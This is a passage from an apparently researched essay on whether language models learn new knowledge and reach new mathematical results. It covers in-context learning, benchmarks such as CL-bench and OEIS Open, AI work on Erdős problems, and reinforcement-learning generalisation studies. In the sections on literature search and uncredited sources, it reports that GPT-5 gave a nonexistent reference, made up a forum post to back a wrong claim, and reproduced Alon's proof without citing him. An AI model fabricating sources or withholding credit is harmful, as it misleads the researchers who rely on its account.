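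Context still beat fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin, when the material was stranger. Lampinen and colleagues built a larger world of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the hardest test, the documents stated only which larger category a category belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest. Having the documents in context hardly helped. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the model markedly worse at using them in context. New facts about familiar sorts of things thus seem easier to use than facts about unfamiliar ones. This is a drawback for research, where both the facts and the terms may be new.

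Fine-tuning caught up with in-context learning when Lampinen and colleagues changed the training data. They put the documents in the model's context, had it write rephrasings and inferences, and fine-tuned it on those as well as the documents. The fine-tuned model often did better than the model with the documents in context. The added text contained no new information, only consequences that the documents left unstated.

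These experiments used only one family of models, which is now old. They scored the probability the model assigned to each listed answer, so the model couldn't reason in writing first. The results are better evidence of a difference between context and fine-tuning than of what current models can achieve with either.

### A language from one grammar book

In 2024 a more realistic test seemed to show that a model could learn a whole language by studying a grammar in its context, as a linguist would. Tanzer and colleagues' benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, gave models a grammar of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with almost no presence online. A model with a long context could translate between Kalamang and English when the book was in its prompt.

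But a grammar book contains both explanations, for example of how the language marks possession, and sample sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* and found that nearly all the improvement came from the sample sentences. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani, which have limited data but were included in the models' training. A conventional translation model fine-tuned for the task performed about as well as a language model with the grammar book.

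The models had learned something, because they could translate a language they couldn't translate before. But they seem to have done it by matching new sentences to translated ones, a skill that pre-training develops extensively, and Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that they made effective use of the explanations. A model may succeed with a document in its prompt without using the part that a human reader would consider essential. Testing the model again without that part would show whether it had used it.

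This result is two years old, and a current model with a long chain of thought might make better use of a stated grammar rule. For translation, Aycock and colleagues recommend collecting more translated sentences and fewer grammatical descriptions.

### Knowledge that exists only in the prompt

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of whether models can apply knowledge they can't have seen before. Experts wrote 500 contexts, spending about 20 hours on each one and its tasks. Some are fiction, such as the complete legal system of an imaginary country. Others alter real material, for instance by changing a scientific definition, or use specialised documents too obscure or too recent for training data to cover well. Each context contains everything a model needs for its tasks. Without the contexts, one model solved less than 1% of the 1,899 tasks, so very little of the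 score can come from recall.

Even with the context, ten leading models solved only 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%. Making GPT-5.1 reason longer raised its score by only 2.5 percentage points, and all the models did worse as the input grew longer.

The scoring makes these numbers look worse than they are. Each task comes with about 17 yes-or-no criteria on average, and an answer that fails any of them counts as a failure. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria while solving 22.6% of the tasks. Most of the criteria, moreover, don't test whether the model understood the new knowledge. By their classification, at least 55% concern local rules about what a valid answer must look like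 or include, and only about 23% clearly concern content. (The rest were ambiguous.)

In one example, a model has to log anomalies in a stream of events. It is given a long document with a rule that if an event number is missing, the log must contain an exact warning phrase. A model that detects the gap but leaves out the phrase fails the task. In three-quarters of the tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by a single criterion, the missed criterion was of this kind.

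Such a slip could mean that the model missed the rule, or that it noticed the rule but didn't apply it. Zhong and colleagues told the model to list the document's rules before answering, and its lists covered 94% of the relevant criteria, even though it hadn't seen those criteria. So it could find the rules but didn't reliably look for them. Requiring models to also answer from their list, check the draft against it and fix any violations raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. Twelve other methods, including searching the context and criticising a draft, each added less than one percentage point. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports a comparable gain for GPT-5.1, from 21.1% to 25.8%, with a method that first extracts reusable skills from the context.

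Most tasks remain unsolved despite these gains, so forgotten formatting rules can't explain all the failures. Dou and colleagues classified GPT-5.1's failures and found that it misapplied something from the context in 62% of them and ignored something in 55% (one answer can do both). Scores also depended on the kind of knowledge. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved looking up and applying laws or regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%, but most models solved less than 15% of the tasks on newly invented mathematical systems. That is a poor score for a skill that research mathematics needs, but all ten models are about a year old, and the newer ones that have since proved important theorems may well do better.

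### Rules that nobody has stated

Models can apply facts and rules stated in a prompt, though imperfectly, and can follow examples of a familiar kind of task. They are weaker when the context contains only data and they have to find the rule themselves, which is the part of in-context learning closest to discovery. In *CL-bench*, these tasks include working out how electrons move in a magnetic field from experimental measurements, and acting within a simulated world. The ten models tested solved about 12% of these tasks on average. GPT-5.1 solved 31% of those with experimental data and 17% of those with observational data.

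This weakness has been shrinking quickly. *DiscoverPhysics* (May 2026), a benchmark of scientific thinking, measures how well a model explains a physical system and how accurately it predicts the system's behavior. GPT-5.4 succeeded on its first attempt 0.9% of the time, GPT-5.5 21.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 26.4%. With five attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at least once in half of the cases. Most of the improvement came in a single model generation, so a failure to find a rule in 2025 is weak evidence about what models can do at the end of 2026.

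A model can also gather the data itself by trying things and remembering what happened. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests this with an obscure board game. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times and can score up to 21 objectives each time, but only the better of its last two games counts. The record of play soon grows too long and software condenses it, so the model needs to keep notes to reliably remember specific details. In the earliest runs, scores stayed roughly flat from game to game. An outside audit found that models left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy.

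Notes seem to be a poor substitute for the full record. In Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which gives models sequences of related tasks, GPT-5.4 earned an average reward of 0.189 with in-context learning alone, 0.148 with a memory system called Mem0, and 0.104 with a notepad.

Results on the board game have still improved. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has seen leading models score above the median human player on average, and occasionally as high as the best. A high score alone doesn't prove that a model learned from playing, because a stronger model might also play a better first game. Epoch AI therefore compares full runs with runs of only two games, in which the model has to score as well as it can immediately. In July 2026, the extra games made no measurable difference or even lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was reaching five more objectives with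 ten games than with two in one version of the test. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from what it learned while playing.

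## What does access to the literature add?

A model working on an open problem rarely has the right documents in its prompt, so it has to find them among millions of papers, many of which were already in its training data. Searching clearly helps models find solutions that people have forgotten. It is less clear that searching helps them produce new ones, and the best test so far found no effect.

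### From a gap in a proof to a cited theorem

A research agent is a program that calls a language model many times, stores the results and chooses the next prompt. *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts from a draft proof. It lists the gaps in the draft, such as a lemma with no proof, and ranks them by how much of the argument depends on each. It then searches for sources that could fill them, using the mathematical objects in a claim, its assumptions, the theorems it relies on and other ways of stating it. For each useful source, the agent records the theorem or technique, the conditions it requires, the claims it might support and the limits on its use. In the next round, the model uses these notes to repair the proof. The agent can't declare the problem solved while a crucial step rests on an unsupported citation.

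A theorem that looks relevant may still not fit. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, write the test out formally. A published theorem has the form H(v) ⇒ C(v), meaning that if an object v meets the conditions H, the conclusion C holds for it. The agent wants to prove a statement ψ(u) about its own object u, and it already has some facts, Δ. It needs a translation θ that turns u into the kind of object the theorem covers, and then it has to show that

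Δ ⊢ H(θ(u)) and Δ ∪ {C(θ(u))} ⊢ ψ(u),

where ⊢ means "proves". In words, the translated object must meet the theorem's conditions, and the theorem's conclusion must be enough to give the statement the agent wants.

A good example is Erdős problem 515, which is whether every function f that is smooth everywhere on the complex plane and isn't a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, report that GPT-5 found the answer in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. That paper studies integrals of e^(−F), where F is subharmonic, which means that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. Setting F = λ log|f| gives the integrals in Erdős's problem, because e^(−λ log|f|) equals |f|^(−λ).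 But log|f| is minus infinity wherever f is zero, so the paper's theorem applies only if its definition of "subharmonic" allows that value. GPT-5 helped the mathematicians find the passages that make clear that it does.

The citation itself can also be wrong. The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked GPT-5 Pro for more detail on one step of a proof, and it gave a reference that didn't exist. When Gowers complained, it named a real and highly relevant paper, but with the wrong authors.

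### Solutions that already existed

A search can find a finished solution, a method that still needs adapting, or a link to another field. Finished solutions have caused the most confusion.

In 2025 the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of Erdős problem 339, which Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. The problem comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, which would have taken a very long time to check by hand. GPT-5 Pro found a published solution on the first query. They then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem listed as open, and it found published ones for ten. Christian Pommerenke had settled problem 1043 in 1961, in a brief remark between two theorems that relied on an earlier paper in German. A published review of Pommerenke's paper had missed the solution.

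According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. Bloom added that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough".

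In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems marked open on Bloom's list, used AI to filter the answers, and had human experts judge the rest. They dealt with 13 problems, five through seemingly new solutions and eight by identifying earlier ones. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

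Even experts had trouble telling new solutions from old ones. Within a week of posting the study, Feng and colleagues moved problem 935 from the new solutions to the "independent rediscoveries" because the AI's solution turned out to have a precedent. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits the study with only four new solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were really open.

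*From Solvers to Research* also sorts AI results on Erdős problems by their relation to earlier work. Among results with no significant human involvement, about 60 had no identified comparable literature, about 25 had comparable work that was found afterwards, and nearly 40 built on already known work. So roughly half had a known precedent.

### A new result by a known method

Problem 728 falls between finding a lost solution and having a new idea. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 it became the first problem on the Erdős list that mathematicians regarded as fully solved by an AI system on its own. Kevin Barreto operated the system, which combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, Harmonic's program for writing formal proofs.

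The problem is to find how large k can be when a!·b! divides n!·k!, where k = a + b − n and n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. The problem needs limits on a and b, because without them there are easy answers with a huge k. The system proved that k can lie between any two fixed multiples of log n, for infinitely many choices of a, b and n.

The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition is then that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. The proof checks this one prime at a time, using Ernst Kummer's theorem that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) is the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For m = 3, C(6, 3) = 20 = 2 × 2 × 5. In base 2 the sum is 11 + 11 = 110, with two carries. In base 5 it is 3 + 3 = 11, with one carry, and in base 3 it is 10 + 10 = 20, with none.

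A suitable m needs plenty of carries for every small prime, and no multiple of an unusually high power of such a prime can lie just above m. The proof counts the numbers between M and 2M that fail either condition and shows that, for large M, they can't fill the range, so at least one suitable m remains.

Most of this had a precedent. Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem, and the idea that digits behave as if random, to show that for any fixed k, the number n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost all n. An even closer precedent is an older Erdős problem that asks for a!·b! to divide n! alone, whose published solutions allow k to be a small multiple of log n. If a!·b! divides n!, it also divides n!·k!, so the answer to problem 728 had already been published for small enough multiples. The AI system's proof extended that answer to every multiple.

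After seeing the result, Pomerance extended the earlier work and reached similar conclusions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes problem 728 as open but minor, and within reach of known methods. Still, others modified the proof to solve problems 729 and 401. People searched the literature for the write-up, so the proof isn't evidence that a model found the right papers by searching.

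### A link between two fields

Nikita Zhivotovskiy and colleagues had just proved a theorem about "ratio covers" when they asked GPT-5 for similar results. Given a set of lists, each with d positive numbers, a ratio cover is a smaller selection from the set such that, for every list in the set, some selected list is at least 1/α times as large in every position. They proved that if the set is convex, about 2^(8d) lists are enough for α = 32. Their aim was to approximate mixtures of probability distributions.

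GPT-5 replied that a ratio cover is essentially an approximate Pareto set, an idea from the study of decisions with several goals. For a buyer who wants a laptop that is both fast and light, an approximate Pareto set is a shortlist that contains, for every laptop on the market, one that is at least nearly as fast and nearly as light. A standard result from 2000 gives such shortlists, but their length grows with the range of possible values.

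Zhivotovskiy and colleagues then extended their theorem to values of α arbitrarily close to 1. For convex sets, the length of the shortlist no longer depends on the range. The link led to a new theorem, although people proved it. Swanson and Smalheiser's software would probably have missed the link, because it looked for shared words and the two fields use different words for the same idea.

### Does searching raise the rate of new solutions?

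People chose which of these successes to report, so the successes can't show whether access to papers makes a new solution more likely. To test this, models would have to try the same problems with and without the papers.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) made this comparison using unproved conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue. A team led by George Tsoukalas had collected 492 of them and used AI to translate them into Lean. Adamczewski randomly sampled 100 and gave models up to $200 to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without internet access. In one version, the models also had the source files of 476,000 mathematics papers, dated up to 2022. Another version had no papers but used a more elaborate agent program.

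Adamczewski tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all three versions. The nine scores ranged from 28% to 41%, and neither the papers nor the more elaborate program improved accuracy. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom later gave models the same papers for harder problems, because future models might make better use of the papers.

The test could have missed a small benefit. With 100 conjectures, a score near 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The share of conjectures solved rose by roughly ten points for each tenfold increase in spending, so doubling the budget would add about three points, and a benefit of that size would have been hard to detect. Adamczewski didn't test the two best models in the study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the papers. They scored 43% to 44% without them.

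Errors in the Lean statements also make any benefit from access to the literature harder to see. One conjecture was about positive whole numbers, but its Lean version included zero, and a model disproved it with zero. No paper would help with such a case. In a mailing list discussion, Adamczewski (2026, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*) advised scepticism about any conjecture that a model had settled for less than $5.

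Miao and colleagues found a larger effect, but on problems that already had solutions. Their agent had to reconstruct 51 published proofs in applied mathematics from the statements alone. It completed 18 without web access, 20 when it could search titles and abstracts from before a cut-off date, and 29 with the live web, where it could find the published proofs. The two extra proofs it completed with abstract search could easily be due to chance, and abstracts seldom contain the details of a method.

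In another case, a stronger model did better without a paper than a weaker one did with it. Gradient descent finds the minimum of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. A recent paper examines how large the steps can be if no step may lower the function by more than the step before it. Its first version proved that any step size up to 1/L works, where L measures how sharply the function's slope can change. Its second version raised the limit to 1.75/L, which is the best possible. GPT-5 Pro, given only the first version, correctly proved a limit of 1.5/L. An internal OpenAI model that could think for hours reached 1.75/L without seeing either version. This is a single case, and the models differed in more than their access to the paper, but extra reasoning can evidently make up for a missing source.

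### Why the papers may not have helped

The most likely reason for the result in *OEIS Open* is that the models had already learned most of what was in the papers. The papers come from proof-pile, a public data set compiled for training language models on mathematics, and all three models are much newer than 2022.

Claude Fable 5 proved one of the conjectures from memory, with no papers to consult, at a cost of $86. The conjecture was that, for every n, the remainders left when the squares 1², 2², …, n² are each divided by n add up to at most (n² − 1)/2. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, below the limit of 12. The proof uses Gauss sums, theta functions and Dirichlet L-series, which are standard tools of number theory that appear in many textbooks.

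There may also have been little to find, since the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references for 47% of the 492 conjectures. The models had only a command line for searching the files, and matching words is a poor way to find a theorem stated in different terms. Even a relevant theorem may have been less useful because the proofs were in Lean. In an ordinary paper, a mathematician can simply cite a theorem, but in Lean the model has to prove it again if it isn't in the standard library. Adamczewski and Bloom note that this can take more work than the argument it supports. A test with ordinary written proofs might therefore give a different result.

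### Where searching should still help

Access to the literature most clearly helps with work published after a model's training ended. *OEIS Open* couldn't test this benefit because its collection of papers stopped in 2022. Access also helps with rare sources, because a model is less likely to recall a passage that appeared once in its training data than a theorem that appeared in hundreds of texts. GPT-5 might therefore fail to recall Pommerenke's remark on problem 1043 even if the remark was in its training data.

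Searching also helps when the exact wording matters. Gowers wanted to show that a certain set of functions was compact, and GPT-5 gave a proof in 22 seconds using the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma. Gowers had never heard of the lemma and looked it up to check that it existed. *MathForm* (2026) tests retrieval on translating mathematical statements into Lean, where every name and definition has to be right, but it doesn't test whether models can solve the problems. Combining retrieval with repeated corrections from a checker raised one model's average pass rate on one measure from 27% to 50%, seven points above the best single component.

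Perhaps the best reason to search the literature is to check whether a result is new. Bloom, Terence Tao and others began to post AI searches that found no solution on the Erdős problems website. Bubeck and colleagues call such a failed search a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. Literature checks do catch mistakes. After a review of an earlier version, *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, removed a group theory problem because its answer was already in the literature.

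A search that finds no earlier solution may still have missed one. Problem 397, one of the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January 2026, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search of research journals alone could easily have missed it.

### Sources that nobody credited

A model can also reproduce a published argument from its weights without citing the source or having any usable record that one exists. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". Adamczewski and Bloom discuss Tao's scale, which runs from repeating a solution in the training data towards combining known results in a way that would count as legitimate research. It can be hard to tell where on this scale a given proof belongs.

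Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan ran into this problem with a question about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. A clique is a group of points that are all joined to one another. A parity check looks at a fixed set of pairs and rejects a graph if an odd number of them are joined. The question is how many checks it takes to reject every graph that consists of a single clique. With three points, one check on all three pairs is enough, because a clique of two points has one line and a clique of three has three, and both numbers are odd.

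A simple random argument shows that about n checks are enough for n points. GPT-5 at first kept answering that a much smaller number would not work, and once made up a forum post to support this. When challenged, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then showed that exactly that many are enough, and thought they had settled a question they had wondered about for years.

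They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same answer and exactly the same proof as GPT-5 nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon. But when someone gave GPT-5 Pro the question in a new conversation and asked what it knew about the problem, it answered correctly and cited Alon's paper.

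## Do controlled experiments show models going beyond their training?

Guruswami and Gopalan couldn't tell whether GPT-5 had derived its proof or recalled Alon's, because outsiders don't know what was in its training data. Controlled experiments remove some of that doubt. Researchers write new problems, choose the tasks a model is trained on, or train it only on old texts, then measure how far the model gets beyond that material. Most of these experiments use small or old models, so they are better evidence of how training works than of what the best current models can do.

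### Harder, combined and unfamiliar problems

Sun and colleagues built OMEGA, the test of exploratory, compositional and transformative generalisation, from 40 problem templates. A program fills each template with fresh numbers and calculates the answer. The difficulty of each template can be varied, for example by changing the size of a matrix or the number of letters to arrange. Their training experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time and tested it before and after.

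To test exploratory generalisation, Sun and colleagues trained the model on the two easiest levels of a template and tested it on harder ones. On logic puzzles, where clues determine who lives in which house, its accuracy started at 30%. Training added 61 percentage points at the levels it had trained on and 53 at the harder ones. In geometry, it added 31 points at the trained levels and 8 at the harder ones. The average gains were 38 points on familiar problems and 19 on moderately harder ones. But the gains shrank quickly as problems got harder. When the model was trained to find greatest common divisors at levels one to four, its accuracy on level five stayed at 3%.

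To test compositional generalisation, Sun and colleagues trained the model on two skills separately, then tested it on problems that combined them. In one pair, the skills were interpreting the shapes inside a polygon and counting nested patterns, and the combined problem was to count nested shapes inside a polygon. Training greatly improved scores on the separate skills, in one case from 13% to over 80%, but scores on most of the combined problems rose by a few points or not at all. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and those gains shrank when one skill was swapped for a related one.

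The transformative tests look like the training problems but defeat the familiar method. In training, the model has to find where −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 equals zero. Any root that is a fraction in lowest terms has a numerator that divides 240 and a denominator that divides 36, so the model can try the candidates until it finds 5, 3 and −4/9. The test asks for the solution of

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0,

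and no fraction works. The trick is to substitute x = t − 2/t, which turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4, and both give x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196.

After training, accuracy on most transformative problems was still close to zero. One set improved by 10 points, but only because the old method worked on its simpler cases. In a set about matrix rank, accuracy on the unfamiliar problems fell from 70% to about 40% after training, although it rose by 56 points on the familiar ones. Practising one method seems to have made the model less likely to try another.

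These results come from one way of training a small model. The training didn't reward combining skills or changing methods, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned neither.

Sun and colleagues also tested four of the leading models of early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) without training them. All four did well on easy problems, but their scores fell towards zero as the problems grew. On one counting problem, they scored zero at the sixth level even with 32 attempts, although a simple program would need to track only 36 cases.

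Arithmetic mistakes don't fully explain the decline. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix-rank problems, calculation made up about 65% of the reasoning at the easiest level and less than 40% at the seventh. The model guessed more instead, even though its calculations were more reliable at the higher levels.

### Giving up on longer problems

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues found the same habit with a cleaner test. They gave a model a made-up grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. For example, a tiny grammar might turn S into A B, A into C D, and B into E F, then replace C, D, E and F with the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72. This grammar produces only "t43 t51 t66 t72", so the model should reject the same symbols in any other order.

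The prompt states every rule, the method for checking a string is standard, and only the size of the problem changes. For a grammar with G rules and a string of ℓ symbols, the usual algorithm takes time proportional to G × ℓ³, so a string twice as long takes about eight times as long to check. Petty and colleagues used 200 random grammars with up to 500 rules of each kind and strings of up to 50 symbols.

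OpenAI's o3 did best, at 70%, while o4-mini scored 59% and GPT-4.1 scored 54%. Guessing would score 50%, and on the largest grammars every model was close to that. The OpenAI models wrote more reasoning as the strings grew, but the amount peaked early, at around a tenth of the limit, and then fell while the problems kept getting harder.

Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. The models mostly applied the rules on short strings but switched on longer ones to guessing from features such as the string's length. One model rejected a string for lacking a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini is hidden, so Petty and colleagues inferred from the length of that reasoning that these models did the same. The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

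The models therefore often had a method that would work but didn't carry it through. This is a serious weakness on an open problem, where a method may have to run for a long time before it produces a result. But it is different from being unable to go beyond the training distribution.

*RELIC* appeared in a journal in July 2026, but Petty and colleagues ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025. The internal OpenAI model that found the best step size for gradient descent could think for hours, so giving up early is not a permanent feature of language models. A current model that can run code could also avoid most of the difficulty by writing a short program to check the string.

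### What many attempts can uncover

Reinforcement learning made Qwen better at logic puzzles, but perhaps Qwen could already solve them, only unreliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this is generally the case.

The experiments compare models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of a model's k attempts passes the check. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts, so a high k shows which problems the model can solve at all.

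Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, which makes the model much more useful, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50% because the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, the same models before that training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share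 of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A base model could reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 that it usually got wrong. For 24 of these, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Lucky guesses are very unlikely in programming, because the code has to pass a series of tests.

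They then checked whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. For a solution of T tokens y₁, …, y_T to a problem x, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where P is the probability that the base model gives each token. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. The trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to the lower ones among the base model's own solutions, so they were the sort of thing it was already likely to write. This check covered only two problems.

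Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made good reasoning more frequent but added no new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised its score at every number of attempts they tested. Sun and colleagues cite another 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*, in which Qwen models gained more than 10 points in accuracy from random or incorrect rewards. A random reward can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out an ability the models already had.

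Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, with modest amounts of reinforcement learning. They left open whether much more training would change the result.

### Learning to combine functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion by testing a skill they knew the model lacked. They invented 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent duplicates, so "aab" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts «» around each character. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "«a»«b»", while the opposite order gives "«a»«a»«b»".

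Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. They then hid the definitions and trained it further on combinations of only some of the functions. They tested it on combinations of the others.

| Second round of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
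| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model in the bottom row also solved about 15% of problems with four functions, although it had never practised with more than two. When it failed, it usually got the structure right but made a mistake on a single function, whereas the other models mostly ignored part of the problem or misread the order of the functions.

The pass@k scores explain much of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues. With one or two functions, the untrained model caught up given enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. With five functions, a model trained on one- and two-function problems led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can hide such a gain, because the base model already solves most of the easy ones.

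The new skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target (for example, 3 × 5 + 7 = 22). A model that had learned the basics of Countdown but had practised combining only strings solved 35% of three-number problems, compared with about 17% for one without the string practice. A model that had practised with strings but hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

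In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled the pre-training. They trained a network from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pre-trained network rarely solved even with far more attempts.

Checking every line the network wrote also let them see how it improved. It first became more reliable at single steps, then began to merge them. In arithmetic, this would be like going from 2 + 3 + 4 straight to 9, or from (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) straight to 5 × 5. The network reused the valid shortcuts, whereas one that imitated its own correct solutions produced many invalid ones.

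The main result held for Qwen3-4B, a 2025 language model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. After training, it could find, within 16 attempts, valid short solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. Some of the shortcuts worked on a type of problem that the training had never required it to solve.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in what the training rewards. Sun and colleagues rewarded separate skills and found that models showed little ability to combine them, and Yuan and colleagues got the same result when they trained on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks improves the single skills too.

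The reward is useless, however, if the model never earns it. Most of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, every attempt fails more than 99% of the time.

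This may explain the results of *Select and Improve* (2026), which seem to conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues. The model had to solve a chain of small algebra problems, using each answer in the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a lot if the model had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, the training didn't help at all, even though the model had every individual skill. Yuan and colleagues started with two-function problems, which their model could already solve some of the time.

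If so, the order of training problems and the amount of training should both matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues the same for much longer training runs. Sun and colleagues describe *ProRL* as finding that training helps most when the base model struggles at first, but they did not see this pattern consistently in their own experiments.

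"Composition" also means different things in these papers. In OMEGA, the model has to merge two different kinds of reasoning, not just do one after the other. Yuan and colleagues ask it to apply functions one after another, so their harder tests are partly tests of longer chains, which Sun and colleagues would call exploratory. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) warn in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems. The success with strings is therefore weaker evidence that models can combine distant ideas than it first appears. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues more broadly that reinforcement learning helps models recombine steps in unfamiliar ways, but only when the steps themselves are familiar.

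Some of the dispute is about what to count as new. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof in about one attempt in a million. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, it will succeed in about 12% of attempts. The training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now find a proof in a couple of dozen attempts that was practically impossible before.

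I expect this effect to matter a lot for open problems, since a long argument can be new even when every step is standard.

But the evidence for it comes from small models. Companies don't publish the base versions of their leading models, so outside researchers can't repeat these comparisons on the systems that now solve open problems.

### Models that know only the past

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew the method they wanted the model to find. A more ambitious test is whether a model can make a real discovery that people made after its training data ends. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one version in February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He suggested training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

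The model would start closer to the answer than readers might expect. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. The model would still have to work out that matter curves space and time, and find the equations that describe the curvature.

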